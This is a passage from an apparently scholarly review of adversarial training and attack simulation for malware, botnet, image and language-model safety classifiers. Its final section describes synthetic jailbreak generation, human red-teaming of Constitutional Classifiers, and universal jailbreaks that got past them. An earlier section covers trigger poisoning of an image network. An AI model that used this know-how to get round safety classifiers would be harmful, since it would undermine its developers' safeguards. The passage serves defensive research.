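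For botnets, PGD and FENCE moved items in similar directions, with average similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. Both also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that had learned from PGD's attacks to rely less on that feature was therefore prepared for FENCE's. For malware, the average similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39. PGD's aggressiveness was 0.02 and AIMED's was 42.26, so AIMED moved files about 2,000 times as far.

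Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that less realistic attacks help if they move items in the same direction as realistic ones, move them about as far, and change the same features. The first two measures distinguish malware from the other two domains, but not text from botnets. DeepWordBug and TextFooler had similarities of 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, as high as for botnets, and were almost equally aggressive, yet training on DeepWordBug gave only partial protection. For text, the researchers point instead to coverage, because DeepWordBug's examples were bunched in the classifier's internal representation while TextFooler's were spread more widely. This explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the results, and three domains are too few to test it.

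AIMED's good result for malware may also be partly an artefact, because AIMED changed 266 of the 24,222 features in every sample. A detector trained on those samples could learn to recognise traces of the tool instead of the malware itself, and would then do worse against a different tool. The study didn't test the retrained detector against a second realistic malware attack. In Tong and colleagues' PDF experiments, detectors trained on working files from one tool often missed files made by other tools.

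### A budget in seconds

One PGD sample takes 0.002 seconds to generate, and 22,650 of them take as much computing time as one AIMED sample. The malware experiment used 1,500 samples from each attack, which gives the following computing times.

| 1,500 samples from | Computing time | Change in detection of AIMED's files |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3 seconds | +0.6 points |
| MoEvA2 | 15 hours | −0.5 points |
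| AIMED | 18.9 hours | +19.0 points |

Out of 1,000 malicious files altered by AIMED, the original detector would miss about 238, the detector trained on PGD samples about 232, and the one trained on AIMED samples about 48. A designer who expects such files should train on AIMED samples, even though generating them takes 18.9 hours. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that AIMED takes one to two minutes per file. At two minutes, the total would be 50 hours, which is still reasonable for a detector that many people will use.

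PGD could produce about 34 million samples in 18.9 hours of computing time, but there is little reason to expect them to help. When Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of such samples from 1,500 to 6,000, detection of AIMED's files stayed flat. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, no amount of computing will change that. A fourfold increase is too small to prove so general a claim, but it is enough evidence to decide against generating more.

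The text experiment comes closer to comparing the attacks at equal generation time. The researchers gave DeepWordBug four times as many training samples, and four of its samples take 0.60 seconds to generate, compared with 0.70 seconds for one TextFooler sample. Training on DeepWordBug still never gave as much protection as training on TextFooler. For botnets, PGD generates 10,000 samples in 20 minutes, while FENCE takes over two and a half hours.

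MoEvA2 had the worst trade-off between running time and protection. It took 79% as long as AIMED but provided none of the protection that AIMED did. Its constraints slowed it down without making its samples resemble real attacks.

A designer can find out which case applies with a short trial. Generating 1,500 PGD samples for training takes three seconds, and producing 100 AIMED files to test the result takes about 75 minutes. If training on the PGD samples substantially raises detection of those 100 files, the designer can stop there. However, the trial requires a working version of the realistic attack, which takes more than computing time to produce.

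### The labour that computing time leaves out

PGD comes in standard software libraries, so a designer only has to prepare the data. MoEvA2 needs a domain expert to write its constraints as formulas. For an attack like AIMED, a developer has to devise changes that leave a real program working, write software to apply them, and set up a sandbox. Because feature extraction can't be reversed, the developer also can't simply follow the gradient and has to find out by experiment which changes work.

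Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided most of this labour by choosing domains where other researchers had already published the tools. They found few such domains, and where several attacks were available, they tended to pick the fastest. Their times are therefore closer to the minimum for a realistic attack than to the typical time.

They give no figure for the labour, but if a specialist needed a hypothetical 400 hours to build an attack tool, that would be about 21 times the 18.9 hours of computing. Once the tool exists, the designer can reuse it on later detectors, whereas fake fingers require new handwork for every person and material.

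In these three domains, an attacker needed at most about four attempts on average to produce one successful example, while the designer needs hundreds or thousands of examples for training. A price per sample that hardly deters the attacker can therefore make realistic training unaffordable for the designer.

### Learning the constraints from data

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, tried to avoid both the expert's labour and the impossible vectors. Their program, CaFA, works on feature vectors in any domain where the data form a table, and it learns from the data which combinations of values can occur together. A web page, for example, can't have 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites. CaFA works in three steps:

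1. It searches the training data for denial constraints, which are sets of conditions that must not all hold at once. It accepts a constraint that up to 1% of the data violate, so that a few malformed records don't hide a useful rule.
2. It alters the vector with a version of PGD that keeps whole numbers whole and categories valid, and limits the attacker's cost.
3. If the result breaks any constraint, a logic solver changes as few further features as possible until the vector satisfies all of them.

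CaFA measures an attacker's effort by how far each numerical feature moves and how many features change. No numerical feature may move by more than one-thirtieth of its range, so if web addresses in the data differed in length by up to 300 characters, the attack could change the length by at most 10. To keep down the number of features changed, the program runs the attack repeatedly, each time holding fixed the feature that contributed least. An attacker who makes fewer and smaller changes will usually have less work.

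Using more constraints catches more impossible records but also rejects more real ones. On data about a bank's customers, a set of 100 constraints accepted 99% of real records but caught only 7% of records that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. A set of 3.5 million caught all the impossible records but accepted only 14% of the real ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a set of 5,000, which accepted 88% of the real records and caught 75% of the impossible ones.

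The next table gives the percentage of attacks that both fooled a neural network and satisfied the learned constraints. C-PGD is a version of PGD with a penalty for breaking constraints.

| Attack | Phishing pages | Bank customers | Income prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CaFA, without limiting the number of features | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
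| CaFA | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

PGD fooled the network every time on all three datasets, so a designer would have learned almost nothing about feasible attacks from its success rate alone. CaFA was also about as fast as PGD. But the feasibility results in the table are based on CaFA's own constraints, which favours CaFA. The result also depends on the designer's choice of constraints. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as the researchers moved from a poor set of constraints to a good one, with no change to the classifier.

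The researchers therefore checked CaFA on 11 real phishing pages. They tried to edit each page and its address by hand to match the altered vector. They built evasive versions of six of the pages (about 55%) that looked the same as the originals, while plain PGD did much worse.

In this test, a version of CaFA that only kept changes few and small did as well as the one with learned constraints, because the learned set lacked the subtler rules about proportions of links. Eleven pages are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that limiting the number of changes is an easy substitute for knowing the rules. Limiting changes helps because an original page satisfies every rule of its domain, and each extra change could break one.

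Ben-Tov and colleagues used CaFA to measure how vulnerable classifiers are, but didn't train any on its output. They expect that running it for every batch of training data might take too long. MoEvA2's failure on malware is also a reason not to assume that vectors that satisfy constraints make good training material.

### When feature-level success rates are too high

A success rate that includes feature vectors no real attack could produce can exaggerate the danger from real attacks. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, found an example in intrusion detection for industrial equipment. Their detector divides network traffic into two-second windows and describes each with five numbers: the packet count, the total bytes, the duration, and the mean and spread of the gaps between packets.

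These numbers depend on one another. Five packets have four gaps between them, so if the mean gap is 0.4 seconds, the packets must span 1.6 seconds. If a feature-level attack lowers the packet count to three without changing the other numbers, the result is traffic that can't exist, because two gaps of 0.4 seconds span only 0.8 seconds.

Ennaji and colleagues compared an attack that changed only the timing of recorded packets with one that edited five traffic features directly and queried the detector after each edit. The direct edits succeeded substantially more often on one category of intrusion. The researchers attribute this to the wider range of changes that direct editing allows, including some that no real traffic could produce. Between about 44% and 67% of the windows altered by their feature-level attacks had values that were mathematically inconsistent with real traffic.

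That percentage is probably too high, because the check evidently also rejects some possible traffic. It flagged many windows from the timing attack, in some categories as many as from the direct edits, even though the program had recalculated those windows from actual packets and their numbers should have been consistent.

Drawing on Pierazzi and colleagues, Ennaji and colleagues also write that feature-level success rates "systematically overestimate" realisable ones. But a feature-level rate is a reliable upper limit only if the search is complete and covers every change an attacker could make, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' proof.

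### The objection that real attackers don't optimise

All these calculations assume that somebody will search systematically for a classifier's weak points. Apruzzese, Anderson and other researchers from industry and universities disputed this in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real-world attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack.

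This makes sense in some domains. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't read the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector and usually can't submit queries to it. An attacker's most practical option is to make simple changes blindly, so most defences against gradient attacks would take substantial resources and provide little benefit.

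Published lists of real attacks provide little evidence to the contrary. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented cases, mainly from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

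The usual reply is that an attacker can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best would follow much the same strategy as its own gradient attack, which calculates which changes to try. The paper does not test this assumption, but earlier experiments support it. EvadeML got past PDF detectors using random edits and the detector's score, and DroidBreaker evaded Android detectors with at most 40 submissions per app. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) adds that optimised attacks run automatically, so anyone who has built a tool can use it on a large scale.

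A lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. An investigator who finds an altered file can't easily tell whether its author used gradients or random search, or just got lucky, and nobody investigates the files a classifier accepted.

The objection still helps a designer set priorities. If most attackers change things blindly, a designer should simulate blind changes first, since they take less work to simulate than optimised ones, and shouldn't accept thousands of false alarms to resist a perfect opponent. But the objection is a poor reason to skip optimised simulations altogether. Tests on disguised malware, for example, missed the weakness in Drebin that an optimised attack revealed.

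### The case for learning from attacks instead

A designer could also skip simulation and rely on the reactive cycle alone. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that under certain conditions this works nearly as well as anticipating attacks. Their paper is about how an organisation's security manager should divide a budget, and doesn't deal with classifiers in particular.

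In their model, an attacker moves through a system in steps, such as breaking into a web server and from there into a database. The defender divides a budget among the steps. An attack a under a defence d costs the attacker

cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e)

where the sum runs over the steps e in the attack, d(e) is the money spent on defending a step, and w(e) is how hard that step is to defend. The defender wants to keep down the attacker's return, which is the payoff divided by the cost.

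Suppose the web server is worth 1 to the attacker and the database 9, w is 9 for the server and 1 for the database, and the defender has 18 to spend. These numbers are invented to match the returns Barth and colleagues report for a similar example.

| Defence | Return from the server alone | Return from server and database |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each | 1/1 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| All on the server | 1/2 = 0.5 | 10/2 = 5 |
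| All on the database | unlimited, since the cost is 0 | 10/18 ≈ 0.6 |

A defender who knows all the values chooses the first row. The reactive defender starts without knowing what anything is worth or even which steps exist. After each attack, this defender gives more weight to the steps the attacker used, with a larger increase for steps easier to defend, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If each use doubles a step's weight, a step used twice has weight 4 and a step used once has weight 2, so they receive two-thirds and one-third of the budget.

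Barth and colleagues proved that over enough rounds

return against the reactive defender ≤ (1 + ε) × return against the best fixed defence

for any ε greater than 0, however small, though a smaller ε requires more rounds. The attacker may know the defender's current allocation and need not behave rationally. The defender has to shift the budget gradually, because one who moves everything to the site of the latest attack does badly.

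The proof depends on several assumptions:

- No single attack is catastrophic, so the defender survives long enough to learn.
- The defender can move the budget freely from one defence to another.
- The defender sees which steps each attack used.
- The attacker's cost rises in proportion to the money spent on a step, so the defender can never block a step completely.
- The rival defence is fixed in advance, or changes only a set number of times.

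Spam filtering fits the first two assumptions fairly well, since a few missed messages do little harm and retraining takes little effort. A fingerprint lock on a bank vault does not, because the first successful fake may let a thief empty the vault. The third assumption is harder for any classifier to meet, because a successful evasion is an item the classifier accepted as legitimate, and the designer learns of it only if a user complains or another system catches it. The fourth describes a large organisation's spending better than it describes a single repair, which may stop an attack entirely or not at all. Barth and colleagues say they left such repairs out.

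The theorem compares reactive defence only with a fixed defence, so it also doesn't show that waiting for attacks is as good as simulating new ones every month and retraining on the results. It does show that anticipating attacks has no automatic advantage, and that a reactive defender saves money by not defending against attacks that never come.

How well a designer can react also depends on the classifier built beforehand. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that if a classifier accepts only a narrow range of items, successful attackers have to imitate legitimate ones very closely. Attacks are then rarer, but harder to notice and to separate from legitimate items when retraining. A looser classifier is easier to evade, but the attacks stand out more. Several defences that did well in simulations may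 therefore make attacks harder to detect, including the biometric fusion rules that enclosed the scores of genuine users. A designer could check for this in the simulation by measuring how far the successful attacks lie from legitimate data, as well as how many succeed.

Observed attacks could also improve simulations that use few resources. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest collecting realistic examples from past attacks and steering an attack like PGD in the same direction and over a similar distance. They haven't tested this, but if it works, a few captured files could partly replace a resource-intensive attack tool.

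## Image classifiers: finding kinds of attack that nobody had listed

Captured attacks can guide a simulation only towards methods that somebody has already used. Image classifier researchers have also searched for weaknesses nobody had thought of. Others have measured how well a defence handles types of attack that its designer deliberately left out of training.

An image classifier is usually a neural network that receives only pixels. During training, it develops internal numbers, called activations, that respond to patterns such as stripes, fur or coloured circles. Researchers in this area use "feature" to mean one of these patterns, rather than an entry in a list that a designer wrote. Image generators, which are networks that produce pictures, represent similar patterns internally. Because no list of these features exists, a designer can't go through them and ask which ones an attacker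 could change, as the designer of a spam filter can with words.

### From a generated patch to a prediction

The usual attack on an image changes many pixels slightly. The change looks like faint noise, so a person learns little from it except that the attack works. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) wanted attacks that a person could describe. They used an image generator called BigGAN to attack ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

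In their main method, the generator produces a small picture, called a patch, and a program pastes it into photographs of one category, such as bees. The program then adjusts the generator's activations, not the patch's pixels, until the classifier takes the bees for another category, such as flies. It looks for the adjustment δ that minimises the average of

L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R

where A is the finished image, made from photograph x by pasting the patch at location l after a random distortion t. C is the classifier and y is the target category. L grows as the classifier's confidence in y falls, and R penalises fine-grained noise. Because the program averages over many photographs and positions, it favours patterns that work on bees in general over quirks of one picture.

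This is an input-level attack by the definitions used for spam and malware, because the classifier receives a complete image. Casper and colleagues call it a feature-level attack.

The patches that turned bees into flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier treats a bee plus colourful balls as a fly. But patches are easy to misread, because their effect may come from a detail that people don't notice. The researchers therefore tested this interpretation with a copy/paste attack, pasting an ordinary photograph of a traffic light, which looks similar to the circles, into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence that the picture showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly.

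Those figures describe a single picture. The researchers tried each copy/paste attack on 50 photographs and published the six on which it raised confidence most. They report confidences for these six but don't report what share of all bee photographs became flies. They had also chosen the pasted object from up to 10 candidates. The result shows that the weakness exists and that a person understood it well enough to exploit it, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

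One of the four published attacks pasted bees into pictures of traffic lights to make the classifier label the pictures "fly". The researchers did not claim this was necessarily an error, and in their next paper they counted it as a failure.

They also tested whether generated patches work when printed and photographed. They made 100 more patches, printed the best 10, and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The classifier's confidence in the intended wrong category averaged 31%, more than half of what the patches had achieved digitally, but it varied greatly between photographs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

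### Searching ordinary images automatically

In the 2021 study, a person had to interpret the patches and choose photographs to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated both steps with a program called SNAFUE. For each pair of categories, it works in four steps:

1. It generates 10 patches as before.
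2. It runs them through the classifier and compares their activations in the next-to-last layer with those of about a quarter of a million ordinary images.
3. It selects the 300 ordinary images with the most similar activations, leaving out any for which the target is among the classifier's ten likeliest answers.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions and keeps the 10 that raise confidence in the target most.

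Step 4 takes 15,000 test images, whereas trying every ordinary image would take over 12 million. SNAFUE computes the ordinary images' activations once and reuses them for every pair, so most of its running time goes to generating patches.

Casper and colleagues knew of nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers from earlier work, and the program found working patches for all nine. They then ran two larger searches. In the first, they paired each of the 1,000 categories with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. In the second, they tried to make the classifier mistake 10 kinds of clothing for 10 traffic-related objects, because clothing often appears with people and a car's vision system must not miss a pedestrian.

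A patch's success rate was the share of photographs that the classifier assigned to the target with the patch, minus the share without it.

| | Similar categories | Clothing and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of categories | 5,000 | 100 |
| Ordinary images kept as patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which a patch worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

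More than nine in ten candidates failed to reach 50%, even between similar categories and after the program had screened them. If a designer keeps only the best patch for each pair, 963 of 5,000 pairs (19.3%) reached 50%. The figure in the last row is much less alarming than it looks, because each pair had 10 patches and 50 photographs, and a pair counted if just one of those 500 combinations succeeded.

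The researchers also pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the target category, screened to the same degree, and 10.4% of these reached 50%. That is a higher rate than SNAFUE's 6.9%, but such a piece may show the target object itself, in which case the classifier's answer is hardly a mistake. The comparison also does not show how much better SNAFUE does than ordinary images chosen at random.

In the clothing search, the generated patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the ordinary images did. Casper and colleagues couldn't tell whether SNAFUE had missed better images or whether few exist for unrelated categories. Either way, a designer who looked only at the generated patches would have expected ordinary objects to fool the classifier far more often than they did in the search.

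SNAFUE runs without human intervention, but a person still has to look at the final patches and say what they have in common. Some results had an obvious explanation in the training data. For example, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope made the classifier label it a carton, and pasting in a young child made it label a tandem bicycle a tricycle. Other errors, such as confusing black and white birds with killer whales, seemed to come from the network's own representation. A designer could respond to the first kind by collecting photographs of envelopes with cats, but Casper and colleagues left such repairs to later work.

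### How often people read the pattern correctly

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable the human step is by planting weaknesses whose cause they knew. They poisoned the training data of a ResNet50 so that the network associated 12 triggers with wrong categories. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Four were changes to the style of the whole image, and four were everyday objects. For example, the network was supposed to classify any photograph containing a fork as a cicada, and it did so about 31% of the time.

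The researchers then used nine methods to generate or find images that made the network choose each wrong category. They showed the 10 best images from each method to 100 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The best methods were SNAFUE and two versions of the generated patches, but none reached 50%. Combining all the methods did slightly better than the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people find the style triggers. People did better than CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

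This test was probably easier than real debugging, because the correct answer was always among the options, and a designer looking for an unknown weakness has no such list. Planted associations also tend to be stronger than natural ones. On the other hand, a designer can quickly check a reading by pasting in a photograph, which the people in the survey could not do. A designer should therefore treat a person's reading of a patch as a guess to test, and expect many guesses to fail.

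### Leaving out whole types of attack

A designer who can't list every type of attack can still estimate how a defence would cope with a new one, by training it on some types and testing it on others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the researchers trained 48 networks on eight types of attack, using 100 of the ImageNet categories. Their measure, which OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced to a wider audience, is

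UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on the same attack)

where both sums run over six attack strengths. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained on that very attack. For an overall score, Kang and colleagues averaged UAR over six types of attack that differ from the two most common in training.

An L∞ attack may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. An L2 attack must keep the square root of the sum of the squared changes under a fixed limit, so it can change a few pixels a lot if it barely changes the others. The next table shows the results as the researchers trained networks against stronger L∞ attacks. The first column gives the largest change allowed per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

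| Training limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR against L∞ | Average UAR on the six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The two scores rose together up to a limit of 4. Training with limits above 8 mostly taught the network to resist L∞ changes and made it worse at everything else. A designer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have picked a limit of 16, although 4 gave better protection against the other types and reduced accuracy less on unaltered images.

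Classifiers trained against L2 attacks scored up to 50.7 against the other types of attack. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power and raised this only to 50.9, so adding a second attack to the training barely helped against types the classifiers hadn't been trained on.

### Eight held-out distortions

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the paper under the same title, with 19 attacks and a new measure. The main test uses eight of them:

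- Wood overlays rings like those in wood grain.
- Glitch cuts a greyed image into horizontal bands and shifts the colours in each.
- JPEG alters the compressed form of the image.
- Gabor covers parts of it with a patterned noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes blocks of the image look coarse.
- Snow adds snowflakes.
- Elastic warps the image.

Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and uses the gradient to find the settings most likely to make the classifier err. In the 2019 version, light snow with optimised flakes exposed more errors than heavy random snow, so a designer who tests only with random bad weather will miss many of the classifier's weaknesses.

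The measure, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. A study with human viewers had checked that the pictures still showed the same thing at that strength. The eight count as unseen attacks because designers may not train a defence on any of them, though they may tune it using the other 11.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. The L∞ column is for changes of up to 4 per pixel, and the last two columns show two of the eight attacks separately.

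| Network | Unaltered | L∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks in training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
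| DINOv2, no attacks in training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to small pixel changes is correlated with robustness to the held-out types but distinct from it. Among the three ResNet-50 networks, training on either pixel attack clearly helped, but the one that resisted L∞ changes best was not the best on held-out types. ConvNeXt-V2 had no resistance to L∞ changes at all and still beat both defended ResNets on UA2. DINOv2, a network trained on a very large scale mostly without labels, had the highest score of all. (Elsewhere in the paper its L∞ accuracy is 27.7%, which would still be well below ViT-base's.)

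The scores for individual attacks help explain why the correlation is imperfect. JPEG spreads its changes across the image, much like the small pixel changes used in training, and the ViT trained on those changes withstood it fairly well. The same network got only 8.1% right under Kaleidoscope, which adds new shapes to the picture. DINOv2 showed the opposite pattern. A designer who has some reason to expect one kind of change more than another therefore learns more from the individual scores than from the average.

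Even DINOv2 misclassified almost three-quarters of the attacked images. Several methods raised the scores of smaller networks, mostly in tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. L∞ training on CIFAR-10 scored a UA2 of 37.3 alone and 45.1 with PixMix, which blends training photographs with other pictures. Another method, learning which kinds of noise to train on, reportedly raised UA2 from 21.4 to 51.1. But the paper also lists a score of 45.8 for ordinary L2 training on CIFAR-10, so much of that gain may reflect a weak baseline.

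The benchmark is limited because researchers wrote its list of attacks too. It measures how well protection carries over between types of attack that they could think of and write as a formula with a gradient. They mention advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers, but didn't compare their eight attacks with such adverts. A high score on the benchmark is better evidence that a classifier will withstand new attacks than a high L∞ score is, but the classifier could still fail against an attack unlike all eight.

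### Newer searches for unlisted failures

Later researchers have used some of these attacks for other purposes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope in experiments on adversaries that change over time. Such reuse can make held-out attacks less useful for testing, because once a designer trains on Wood, a good result against it is no longer evidence about unlisted attacks. Researchers therefore have to keep inventing new types.

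*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) automates the search for failures in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. It argues that handmade benchmarks are laborious and cover only the failures people think of. It instead trains a questioner, by trial and reward, to adapt its questions to the weaknesses of one particular model. The paper scores the questioner on the variety of failures it finds as well as their potency, since it could otherwise do well by repeating one successful trick.

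*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a similar search in which a stronger model tests a small one and catalogues its weaknesses, with a severity score for each group. The researchers started the catalogue with hypotheses from their own error analysis. Over successive rounds, the stronger model rewrote all of them and added categories they hadn't covered, including refusals, hallucinations and gibberish arithmetic.

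These categories were new to the catalogue, but hallucination and refusal are familiar problems in such models, so the result is better evidence that the search can go beyond its starting list than that it finds failures unknown to the field. Both programs look for ordinary inputs that cause failures rather than simulating an attacker as SNAFUE does, though an attacker might find some of those inputs useful. Automation also means that a model, rather than a person, judges what counts as a failure. If the stronger model makes the same mistake as the small one, it will probably accept the wrong answer and leave the weakness out of the catalogue.

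## Safety classifiers for language models: synthetic attacks and altered activations

A language model can write attacks on another model as well as test questions for it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses such attacks to train safety classifiers. These are programs that read a language model's inputs or outputs and block messages that request or contain dangerous information.

Safety classifiers for language models have to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model's developer trained it to refuse. A synthetic jailbreak is an input-level attack because it is an actual message, but a designer can generate thousands of them without having to mould a fake finger or rebuild an app for each one.

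*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct information on many questions and could not check the answers. A jailbreak that works on only one question would therefore help much less.

### From written rules to training examples

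The designer first writes a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Language models then turn the rules into training data:

1. A model without safety training writes questions for each category, and harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
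2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
3. The model without safety training also receives descriptions of known kinds of jailbreak and writes new attacks.
4. The designers add harmless messages collected from contractors.

The permitted list keeps the classifier from blocking too many legitimate questions. If the designers learn of a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

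Sharma and colleagues had also tried training the guarded model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, the protection did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to program code.

### Stopping an answer partway

The system uses two classifiers, both made by training existing language models further. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model writes it. The output classifier can stop the answer after any token (a word or part of a word), so it has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole answer will be harmful.

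Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and let pₜ be the probability of harm that the classifier gives after token t. Training minimises

λN + Σ B(y, pₜ)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the answer. B is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. N measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token, and including it with a weight of λ discourages the classifier from fitting the labels too narrowly.

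Suppose the system stops an answer when the probability exceeds 0.5, and the first three probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer ends at the second token, so the later drop to 0.2 makes no difference. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replace pₜ with the highest probability so far. They do this gradually because, if they used the highest probability from the start, only the highest-scoring token would affect training, which can make training unstable.

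### Human testers and synthetic tests

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with human attackers and a later version with synthetic attacks. The good results in the table therefore come from two systems, which had different rules and refused very different amounts of ordinary traffic.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons |
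| Test | 183 active human testers, about 4,720 hours | synthetic jailbreaks of kinds left out of the training variations |
| Result | no universal jailbreak in 113 reports | success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Ordinary conversations refused | about 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing | more than the later version | 23.7% |

The human testers worked through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. The estimate of their total hours relies on their own reports and is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

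A program graded each answer against those from a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well. No report reached this standard on all ten questions, though nine reached it on more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some of the answers that counted were probably much less useful than their scores indicate.

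Simon Willison objected on his weblog to making a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a partial reply with a model they present only as an illustration. In it, a weapon takes many steps to make, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to every one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which seems doubtful because a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on similar ones.

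The human test also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the error had let part of each answer through after the output classifier had flagged it. Running the classifier on stored prompts would not have revealed the error.

For the later version, the researchers generated 5,681 attempts using techniques and text changes absent from the training variations. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. This check has the same purpose as opening altered PDF files in a sandbox, since a jailbreak that gets no useful answer isn't an attack. However, they set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak collection. If that collection included the held-out attempts, the test was not fully independent, although adjusting two thresholds probably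 had little effect.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against a version trained with the improved method, which refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the testers had written those prompts against the prototype, so the result probably overstates how well the improved version resists attacks.

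### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran new human tests on a system with separate input and output classifiers. Testers found four jailbreaks, each taking 27 hours on average, that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This system was similar but not identical to the one that had stopped over 95% of synthetic attacks. A low average success rate can therefore coexist with a few jailbreaks that work almost every time, which are the ones the designers most want to prevent.

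Some attacks also made the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Counting how often attacks get past a classifier can therefore overstate the danger, as it did with modified apps that no longer worked. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loss varied between attacks, so attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

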